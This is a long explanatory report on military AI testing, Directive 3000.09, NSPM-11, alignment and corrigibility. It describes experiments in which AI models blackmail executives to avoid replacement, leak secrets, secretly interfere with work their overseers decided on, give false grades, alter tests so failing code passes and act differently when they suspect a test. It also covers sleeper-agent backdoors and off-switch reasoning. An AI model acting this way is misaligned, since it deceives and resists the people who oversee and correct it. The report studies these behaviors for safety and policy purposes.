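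If the software recognized every real missile and mistook only one friendly sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would report about two false missiles over 41,000 sorties, alongside the nine real ones. Almost one in five of its missile reports would be wrong, even though it classified 99.995 percent of friendly sorties correctly. The true error rate was probably higher, because many of those sorties never came near a Patriot. A test with many missiles and few friendly aircraft would not have revealed the problem.

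Afterward, the Army changed Patriot's identification software and gave the units satellite radios so that an isolated battery could check with headquarters. It also asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, to study the crews. Hawley found that they had trained mostly on rote drills and trusted the automation uncritically. He recommended improving the training and rethinking what the machine should do by itself.

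Directive 3000.09 exempts weapons that intercept missiles in defense of a base from senior review. Systems like Patriot, the type of weapon involved in the best-known accidents of this kind, would therefore very likely skip that review, though not the testing. They are exempt because nobody can intercept a ballistic missile without a great deal of automation, and the Pentagon had used such defenses for decades. The exemption rests on the assumption that familiar weapons are well understood, but Patriot was already familiar when the accidents happened in 2003.

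### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have expected some accidents of this kind even with better testing. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, meaning that the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators can't see. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to correct mistakes. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they are inherent in the design, even if they are rare.

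At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel showed that a valve had been signaled to close. The valve had stuck open, and operators reduced the emergency cooling when the reactor needed it. The crew that shot down the Tornado was similarly misled. The dead transponder, missing radios and broad criteria for identifying missiles were each survivable alone, but together they made the aircraft look like a missile, and the crew had only a minute, which was too short to discover the mistake.

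Scharre applied Perrow's theory to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for CNAS. He argued that militaries can reduce accidents through testing and training but can't eliminate them, so they should also ask how much damage a weapon could do before a person regains control. Someone who notices that a semi-autonomous weapon is hitting the wrong things can stop selecting targets. A fully autonomous weapon might go on attacking until it runs out of ammunition, and every other copy might have the same flaw.

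The risk of running the same software on many weapons is easy to underestimate. Suppose each of 100 batteries has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a certain friendly aircraft for a missile. If different crews make these mistakes independently, one battery will err on average, and the chance that five or more do is about one in 300. If the mistake comes from software that all the batteries share, the average is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 err together. A tester who measures only the average error rate will not see the difference.

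Researchers on "high-reliability organizations" are less pessimistic than Perrow. They have studied groups that run dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE, the safety program it created after the *Thresher* sank in 1963. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that Perrow's two properties are vague and that few real accidents fit the theory. The Patriot shootdowns don't fit it neatly either. According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks and nobody had fixed the problem, so if he is right, the shootdowns were partly due to ordinary negligence.

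Scharre's advice doesn't depend on who is right about this. If accidents are even somewhat likely to get past the testers, it makes sense to cap the damage from each one, as the directive's limits on time and area do. But SUBSAFE's record comes from slow, repeated inspection in peacetime, and the Pentagon's new emphasis on speed makes that routine hard to copy.

### Accidents in machine learning

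A few months after Scharre's report, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of accident problems. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges from the poor design of an AI system. They used a cleaning robot as their running example and avoided extreme scenarios about superintelligence. A military officer could have read most of the paper without finding its concerns foreign.

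| Problem | What the cleaning robot does | Closest match in Directive 3000.09 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distributional shift (conditions differ from those in training) | Uses habits from a factory floor that are dangerous in an office | "Unanticipated situations on the battlefield"; realistic testing |
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the faster route | Collateral damage as a form of unintended engagement |
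| Unsafe exploration (harm while trying things out) | Pokes a wet mop into an electrical outlet | Testing of software changes, a partial match |
| Scalable oversight (people can't check every decision) | Throws away a phone because it can't ask about every object | Clear displays and feedback for operators, a partial match |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the job) | Covers a mess so that it no longer sees one | None |

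The two communities' concerns overlap most in the first row. Patriot's designers prepared it for one kind of airspace and the Army used it in another, a problem AI safety researchers call distributional shift. In the second row, both communities worry about a machine that completes its task but damages something nearby.

*Concrete Problems* says almost nothing about enemies and treats security as a neighboring field. To a soldier, this is a serious omission, because an enemy will look for the conditions in which a system fails and then create them.

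The directive, by contrast, omits systems that work well toward the wrong goal. The causes it lists are breakdowns, mistakes, surprises and enemy action. If engineers train an interceptor's software in simulation and reward it for every missile it destroys, but forget to penalize it for hitting anything else, it will learn to fire at every doubtful track. This will happen without any malfunction, bug or enemy interference. If the testers also count only destroyed missiles, the software will pass with a high score.

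As written, the directive still seems to cover this case, because its list of causes is explicitly incomplete and an interceptor that shoots at airliners is plainly not performing "as intended." But people use a list of causes to decide what to look for, and this one leads them to look for faults and attackers.

The Tornado case falls somewhere in between. The software correctly applied criteria that were wrong for Iraq. Engineers could read and rewrite those criteria afterward, but they may have no written criteria to correct in a system that has learned its objective from rewards.

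### The overdue revision

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and required a review every year after that. The administration had still not published a new version in late September, Tan (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. There was no public sign of one in early December either, so the 2023 text still applies unless the Pentagon has replaced it without an announcement.

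The hints about the directive's contents conflict. In the memorandum, Trump requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." But at United Nations talks in Geneva in September, American and Russian diplomats struck from a draft text the requirements that AI weapons function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, according to a Washington Post report summarized in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Governments often refuse to make international commitments to things they already do, so the deletions are weak evidence about the directive.

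Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots is to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

Trump's memorandum requires "steerability," meaning the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This requirement could do much to close the gap in the directive's list. If the Pentagon carries it into the new directive, testers will have a reason to ask which objectives a weapon is pursuing, as well as whether it works.

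## Unreliable systems and misaligned ones

Defense engineers test whether a new system performs as specified. The Department of Defense focused on the same question in Directive 3000.09, which is meant to "minimize the probability and consequences" of failures. Alignment researchers instead ask what the system has learned to pursue. That was rarely an issue with military software in the past, because programmers wrote its rules by hand. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software made it miss an incoming Scud missile, and 28 American soldiers died. The error was in a calculation, and engineers can trace such errors by reading the code.

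Developers train a neural network on data, and its behavior comes from as many as trillions of numbers adjusted during training, which nobody can read like ordinary code. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the defense think tank CNAS, argues that the Pentagon should therefore treat misalignment as a separate problem from unreliability. Although written for national security readers, the paper relies mostly on experiments by AI labs, and Coefficient Giving, the AI safety funder, supported it.

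### The agent that learned to go right

In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to run obstacle courses and reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. The agent got there every time. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It could still handle the obstacles, but it had learned to go right rather than to fetch the coin.

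If the testers had run another 1,000 courses without moving the coin, an agent that had learned to fetch coins and one that had learned to go right would both have passed them all. The testers still would not have known which agent they had. They could have found out with a single course that had the coin on the left.

CNAS sees three differences between a misaligned system and one that is merely unreliable. One, which the coin agent illustrates, is that a wrong objective can go undetected in testing as long as it happens to produce the right behavior.

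Greater capability usually reduces failures caused by weakness, but it can make a misaligned system's failures worse. For example, a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will find more of them as it becomes more capable.

Finally, a misaligned system's errors are more likely to compound. If logistics software plans 100 shipments and gets each one wrong by a ton, random errors will mostly cancel out, and the total will typically be off by about 10 tons. But if the software has learned to favor one depot, every error goes the same way and the total is off by 100 tons. CNAS adds that a misaligned system may also resist attempts to correct it.

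An engineer could object that ordinary faults share most of these features. A bent gunsight throws every shot to the same side, and better ammunition won't help. A good robustness test would also include moving the coin. This objection is fair for the coin agent, which had no concept of a test or of deception, but weaker for frontier models, whose training text contains a great deal about both. CNAS worries most about a model that can recognize its own misalignment and conceal it.

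### What the official definitions cover

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office publishes a lexicon that defines alignment as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values" in their behavior and outputs. The office took the entry from a list of keywords for BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tests for language models. Another entry describes the "alignment problem" as a mismatch between an AI's responses and people's "moral or aesthetic preferences."

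Both entries are under "AI Ethics and Governance," while those on enemy attacks are under "Security" and those on benchmarks are under "Performance and Evaluation." An officer who looked up Hegseth's "imperfect alignment" in the lexicon could easily conclude that he meant an ethical problem and leave it to the ethics staff. CNAS uses the narrower definition common among safety researchers, which concerns only whether a system pursues its intended objectives. It acknowledges that some researchers also use "alignment" for the wider ethics of AI's effects on society.

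The White House avoided the word in NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, and defined four other properties. The coin agent is a useful test of how much each term covers.

| Term | Meaning | Does the coin agent have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability (NSPM-11) | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Yes, as long as the coin is on the right |
| Robustness (NSPM-11) | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | No |
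| Steerability (NSPM-11) | People can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives | Probably, since training on more varied courses could teach it to fetch the coin |
| Controllability (NSPM-11) | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Yes, if someone is watching |
| Alignment (Pentagon lexicon) | It represents human preferences or values | Hard to say |
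| Alignment (CNAS) | It pursues the intended objectives | No |

Steerability is the closest of the four to alignment. The White House referred to a system's "internal behavior," which goes further than testing only its results. But steerability is people's ability to direct a system, which they hope to use to make it aligned. A steerable system can still be misaligned. The coin agent, for example, is probably steerable but certainly misaligned.

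The definition also does not specify who sets the "given" objectives. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, interprets it as "steerable to the commander's intent" in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz. Safety researchers usually refer to developers *or* operators, which works only when both want the same thing.

The memorandum is weaker on testing than on definitions. It asks for the four properties in a system's design, but its testing requirement lists confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, only one of which is among the four. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) goes further and promises assurance that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable.

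The White House's definition of AI incident response has a similar gap. It covers "performance degradation" and the loss or spillage of data, but a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may show neither.

The director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, had until October 3 to submit standard testing methods, which could fill these gaps. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the White House put no office in charge of assurance and provided no money for it. Their criticism is a little too harsh, because the memorandum does assign the writing of the testing methods. But it doesn't specify who must run the tests, and its plans for assurance research depend on funding from Congress.

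Observers disagree about whether this is new. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the testing language as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change. Nguyen's warning that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it seems more important than either view, because steerability is much harder to verify than reliability.

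### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025, is the best-known evidence that models may pursue goals their operators reject. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex," an AI that handled a fictional company's email, and told Alex that its primary goal was to serve American interests. The model could learn from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive planned to replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared this outlook, and that the executive was having an affair.

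Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and Alibaba's Qwen3 in 9 percent, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, none of the models used blackmail.

A second scenario was set at a military contractor. Emails assured the model that nobody would replace it, and a supposed rival company that shared its goal asked for confidential defense blueprints. The models had no proof that the request was genuine, but every one leaked the blueprints, at rates from 4 percent of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100 percent for three others.

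This result poses a problem for NSPM-11's definition of steerability. The models had been given the objective of serving American interests, and they pursued it to the point of leaking an American contractor's secrets. A tester who checked only whether a model pursued the "given set of objectives" might have passed them. Explicit prohibitions only partly prevented the behavior. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96 to 37 percent, and leaks fell from 96 to 75 percent in a version where the model also faced replacement.

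Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86 percent of runs when Anthropic gave it no goal and only threatened to replace it, while GPT-4.1 no longer did so under the same conditions.

Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and CNAS considers this reasonable. Anthropic's own account supports much of the criticism. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more, and they removed the honest alternatives, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. They knew of no case of such misbehavior in real use. So the 96 percent figure is not an estimate of how often a deployed model will blackmail anyone.

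CNAS replies that failure in a contrived scenario is still failure, and that it limits what developers can promise about less contrived ones. This argument is stronger for military systems than for commercial ones, because an enemy who learned how a model behaves under such pressure would have good reason to create the scenario deliberately, perhaps by forging emails.

Models have misbehaved less severely under more ordinary conditions. In OpenAI's tests on conversations that resembled real use, GPT-5 sometimes invented facts or citations, or claimed to have done things it hadn't, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered tests to make failed code appear to work, even when instructed not to.

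### Newer results from 2026

Developers have since made progress on the blackmail problem. Anthropic reported that training Claude on a small set of chats in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas reduced the rate of such misbehavior to zero. The chats looked nothing like the email scenario, so Claude had probably learned something more general than how to pass that test.

But in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models and found several. In one scenario, an AI agent working at an AI lab objected to an experiment that its human colleagues had decided to run. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 runs and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never interfered secretly, though many of them intervened without permission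 and told the team. The researchers warn against using these numbers to rank the models, because they had adapted the scenario to a few of them.

Another experiment used models as graders, as developers increasingly do. The grader had to state whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no, because the other model had refused the task on ethical grounds. In some cases, the task was to help with surveillance of citizens. In one version, the grader was told that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, and Claude Mythos Preview falsely answered yes in 86 percent of 90 attempts. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 17 percent.

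Lynch and colleagues then wrote a stricter definition of following instructions, and false answers fell from 86 to 7 percent. Defense engineers can take some encouragement from this, because a better specification removed most of the problem. In about three-quarters of attempts, however, the model now failed to give an answer in the required form. Usually it openly refused to grade, which is at least easier to notice than a false grade.

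CNAS recommends that agencies buy models from at least two independent developers, partly so that one model can check another. The grading experiment supports this advice. Every refusal under review came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and graders from other companies gave false answers at most 14 percent of the time. But the researchers had picked refusals that reflected values Claude tends to defend, and other companies' models may be just as partial about something else.

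### Models that notice the test

Military testing relies on the assumption that a system will behave in the field as it did on the range. That assumption can fail for a missile because the weather is different, and for a frontier model because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time on some misalignment tests, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with this awareness, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more. CNAS adds that reinforcement learning, which drives much of the recent progress in AI, seems to make models more aware of tests.

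Anthropic had already measured how much this might matter in its blackmail study. It asked Claude Opus 4 to work out, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Over 500 runs, the model concluded that the situation was a test 65 percent of the time and real 21 percent of the time, and reached no conclusion in the rest. It used blackmail in 6.5 percent of the runs it called a test and 55.1 percent of those it called real. A tester who pooled these two groups would report a rate of about 19 percent, roughly a third of the rate in the runs the model took for real.

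Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior. Models also don't always behave better when they suspect a test. In the lab scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in seven of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in an evaluation, and in four of the other eight. There were too few runs to show a difference, but there is no sign that suspicion made the model more careful.

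Testers could try to catch deception by reading a model's reasoning, since models sometimes write out a plan to deceive. CNAS warns the government not to penalize models for writing such plans. If the Pentagon rejected every model that wrote about deceiving its user, developers would have an incentive to train models to stop writing about it, and the deception could continue undetected. This advice conflicts with a common practice in defense contracting, in which testers report a fault and the supplier eliminates it.

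Hidden faults can also survive attempts to remove them. Anthropic deliberately trained "sleeper agent" models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behavior.

CNAS therefore recommends exercises that start by assuming the model is misaligned. A red team, which plays the adversary, gets the access the model would have, such as the ability to send email or open a code repository, and looks for ways to do harm undetected. Defense testers know how to run this kind of exercise, and it lets them check whether the safeguards work as specified without having to determine whether the model has hidden goals. Assuming misalignment also seems less far-fetched since AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026.

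Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed something similar in law. Their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report evaded safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions" by their models, along with theft and sabotage (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies would have seven days to report worrying behavior after finding it material. Anthropic had already used the insider comparison, likening a misaligned model to a trusted employee who begins to work against the company.

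The comparison gives security officials a familiar way to handle misalignment without first agreeing on whether a machine can have goals. It is limited because a company can report only the problems it notices, and a model that recognizes tests may show few signs of misalignment during them.

### Deceiving the enemy but not the commander

AI developers have mostly tried to make their models helpful, honest and harmless, but military work can require withholding information from people without clearance, deceiving an enemy and using force. CNAS therefore considers aligning models for military use meaningfully harder than aligning them for commercial use.

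Suppose a model runs a decoy operation, sending the enemy false radio messages about a division that doesn't exist. The same model must tell its own commander exactly how well the deception is working, and politely refuse to reveal an informant's identity to an analyst who isn't cleared to know it.

A model that manages this is aligned by CNAS's definition, since it is doing what its operators intend. Whether it is aligned by the Pentagon lexicon's definition is less clear, because lying to people conflicts with many people's moral preferences. NSPM-11's definition of steerability covers the ability to train the model for deception, but does not require the deception to be limited to the enemy.

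The main technical worry is that lying will spread from one situation to others. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks for reward became more likely to deceive and sabotage in unrelated situations. Surprisingly, telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented the wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated.

If deception works the same way, developers might do better to train a military model openly for authorized deception than to train it to always be honest and then order it to lie. This extrapolates from coding, and CNAS notes that little research has examined whether military settings make models more prone to misbehave. Even if the lying did not spread, the model would still have to identify the enemy correctly, because it would treat an enemy who passed for its commander as entitled to the truth.

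Testing would also become harder. An evaluator who catches a commercial model being deceptive knows that something is wrong, but an evaluator of a military model would have to decide whether each deception was authorized. Intelligence services face the same difficulty with their officers, but they can vet them over many years, while the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days.

### Whether talk of alignment weakens safety standards

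Khlaaf and Myers West think attention to what AI systems intend has already done damage. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism," by which they mean adopting the vocabulary of safety engineering while abandoning its requirements. In their view, alignment and safety are different properties. For example, a missile that does exactly what its commander intends is still unsafe if its exhaust burns the launch crew.

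One of their examples is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to produce targets. They argue that a safety case should show that a system meets a target, and that in a democracy the target should come from public deliberation, not from the company selling the system. They also criticize AI labs that claim, for example, that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, but do not define a catastrophe or quantify the claim.

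They argue that this looseness has done political harm. In a 2025 speech, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called for building things such as reliable power plants instead. Power plants are reliable largely because of safety engineering, but Vance could mock "safety" once the word had come to suggest speculation about machine intentions. Hegseth's later phrase "imperfect alignment" fits the complaint well, because nobody can check whether a system is imperfectly aligned to an acceptable degree.

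Traditional standards do have numbers. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail when a system calls on it. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that a system meets a given level need enough trials to bring that chance below 5 percent:

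| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failure | Trials without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | About 30,000 |

Alignment experiments are far smaller. A model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs of the lab scenario could still, with the same confidence, do so up to 14 percent of the time, which is too often for even the lowest level. A hundred runs without secret interference would lower that limit to about 3 percent. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, not trying to certify anything, but officials who cite such results as evidence that a model is safe would be making the mistake that Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

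CNAS offers a reply, without naming Khlaaf and Myers West, that traditional testing worked reasonably well for software whose explicit rules engineers could trace, but neural networks have no such rules. The numbers in the table also hold only if trials resemble real use and the system behaves the same way in both. A model that recognizes tests could pass 30,000 trials and still fail in real use.

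This is a good argument for adding new tests, but not for tolerating more failures. The number of acceptable deaths doesn't depend on whether engineers can read the software. Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly answer that if nobody can show that a system meets the threshold, the Pentagon shouldn't use it where lives are at stake. They accept that strict standards would rule out many AI systems for military use.

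Their position is weaker where they treat the goals of AI systems as speculation. They wrote before the blackmail study and the grading experiment, and anyone preparing a safety case today would have to include the possibility that a model behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested. Safety engineering can accommodate this, because a safety case has to deal with every hazard, whether it comes from a stuck valve or a badly learned objective.

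The Pentagon's way of buying AI makes such a case hard to build. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast it with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and no certificate covers vehicles in general. A frontier model is a general product that different offices may use to summarize reports, write code or rank targets, and each use would need its own case. Models also change constantly, so Kane and Chaudhry consider the practice of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. Testers would need to run 1,000 trials a day to complete 30,000 for a single use within the 30-day deadline. Computers can run that many in simulation, but people would still have to establish that the simulation resembles war.

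## What "human control" means to each side

Nearly everyone who writes about military AI wants people to stay in control of it. For the Pentagon, control mainly means that a commander has the authority to decide when to use force, gives orders through an intact chain of command and answers for the result. For alignment researchers, control depends on whether the system itself accepts correction. A commander may have full authority over a system that evades correction, and one that accepts correction is little help if nobody notices that it needs correcting.

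### Judgment and the loop

The Pentagon's basic rule on human control, which dates from 2012, is in Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Human Rights Watch complains that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. For example, a crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to decide, while planners choosing a building to bomb may have days.

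Scholars and journalists more often describe control by a person's place in a "loop" of decisions:

- **In the loop:** the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target.
- **On the loop:** the weapon attacks by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it.
- **Out of the loop:** the weapon chooses and attacks targets after launch with nobody supervising.

Weapons with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop correspond roughly to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The same hardware can move from one category to another. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack.

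Officials also use terms like "in the loop" loosely. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official cites Directive 3000.09 to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop." The directive does not require that, and it sets out a review process for fully autonomous weapons. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch the weapon.

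Eric Wesley, a retired Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defense technology company, think a human decision made before an attack can be enough. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), they imagine a commander who authorizes a system to attack enemy armored vehicles for one hour within a fixed area, after setting confidence thresholds and abort procedures. They argue that human judgment has already shaped this mission, and that an operator awake for 18 hours may add nothing by clicking "approve" with seconds to spare. But they want direct human review to be strictest for systems that operate in populated areas or select people as targets.

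Wesley and Poynton were responding to a House bill from July 2026. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as ensuring that people make the final decision on lethal force. The bill's wording is weaker. It calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop," so oversight alone would satisfy it.

### Machines that accept correction

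Safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues gave the standard definition in 2015. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarizes it, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, and preserves and repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons. Under the philosopher Elliott Thornley's narrower test, the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press.

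A machine can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct, because almost any goal gives it some reason to stay on. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

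In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or show a person the plan and let the person decide. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

- **Acting:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- **Switching itself off:** 0.
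- **Deferring to an informed person,** who allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by deferring to the person, whose decision reflects something the robot doesn't know. A robot that is certain of a payoff of +10 gets 10 whether it acts or defers, so it gains nothing by deferring. If it also thinks the person will wrongly block the action one time in ten, deferring is worth only 9 on average, and the robot has a reason to disable the switch.

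The value of deferring depends on the person being informed. If the person approves every plan, deferring is worth −2, the same as having no oversight. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes wrong to defer to a human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. The more confident the robot is, the less human error it takes for the robot to stop deferring. The table keeps the same payoffs, but the person now makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad.

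| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if the person errs less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*q* | 43% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*q* | 10% of the time |
| 98.8% | 9.64 | 9.88 − 10.12*q* | 2.4% of the time |

The last row uses a figure from Wesley and Poynton, who cite John Murray, a retired general. Murray recalled that the Army could consider a tank gunner ready for battle after he correctly identified 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards. Experimental algorithms scored about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. Wesley and Poynton use the comparison to question why human action should be the standard for safety. If the same figures are applied to the off-switch game, a robot that is 98.8 percent confident would have no reason to accept correction from someone who errs 20 percent of the time.

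Image-recognition software doesn't decide whether to obey anyone, so the algorithms Murray described don't pose this threat, though it could matter for an agent that plans its own actions. The table may also make deferring look worse than it is, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

Making the robot less confident helps only up to a point. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyzes a later version of the game and finds that when people reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

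### The "governable" principle

The Pentagon came closest to corrigibility in the AI ethical principles it adopted in 2020. One principle is that AI should be "governable," which includes people being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the 2023 directive requires weapons designers to follow these principles.

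Engineers can let an operator stop a simple drone by giving it a radio link and an abort command. An enemy may jam the link, but the drone itself will not interfere with it. An AI agent that can plan and send email is harder to control. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, a fictional executive had the authority to replace the model, and several models used blackmail to try to prevent the replacement.

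Read strictly, the principle already rules out such a model, because people can't reliably deactivate a system that resists deactivation. But it gives testers no way to recognize one. A successful shutdown on a test range shows only that the system shuts down there. It may not do so halfway through a mission or when it detects no sign of a test. Someone also has to notice the unintended behavior before using the switch, and a deceptive system could hide that behavior. In practice, the principle assumes much of what corrigibility researchers are trying to achieve, as does "controllability" in the White House's NSPM-11.

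Corrigibility research has its own gap, because it leaves open whom the machine should obey. The off-switch game has one person in it, and Soares and colleagues wrote about machines that accept correction from their programmers. A commander would be alarmed to learn that a contractor's programmers could alter a weapon during an operation. An enemy could also easily defeat a weapon that shuts down for anyone who asks. The military therefore needs machines that accept correction only from the right people, and it needs a chain of command to specify who those people are.

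### When a person approves every strike

In 2026, the United States relied heavily on AI decision-support systems, which analyze information and recommend targets or courses of action to a person who decides. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover these systems because they aren't weapons. They argue that the systems have escaped scrutiny because officials assume human judgment stays intact as long as a person makes the decision.

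In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, analysts ask a system for targets and get a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of the harm to civilians. One target is about to move, so an analyst asks for new options using only nearby aircraft. The system proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. Officers can still refuse, but they won't see a better target that the system left off the list, and the estimate comes from the same system whose advice they are supposed to check. They warn that a model which tells people what they want to hear might understate civilian harm when the true figure would hinder the mission.

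Maven is the main American example. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before the Iran war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In Iran, it reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes, which had once taken hours or days. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration was authentic in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

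That is an average of one target every three minutes. Staff can review many targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day with Claude. Spending ten minutes checking each one would take about 830 hours, or just over 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon could easily afford them, though it would lose some of the staff savings that make Maven attractive.

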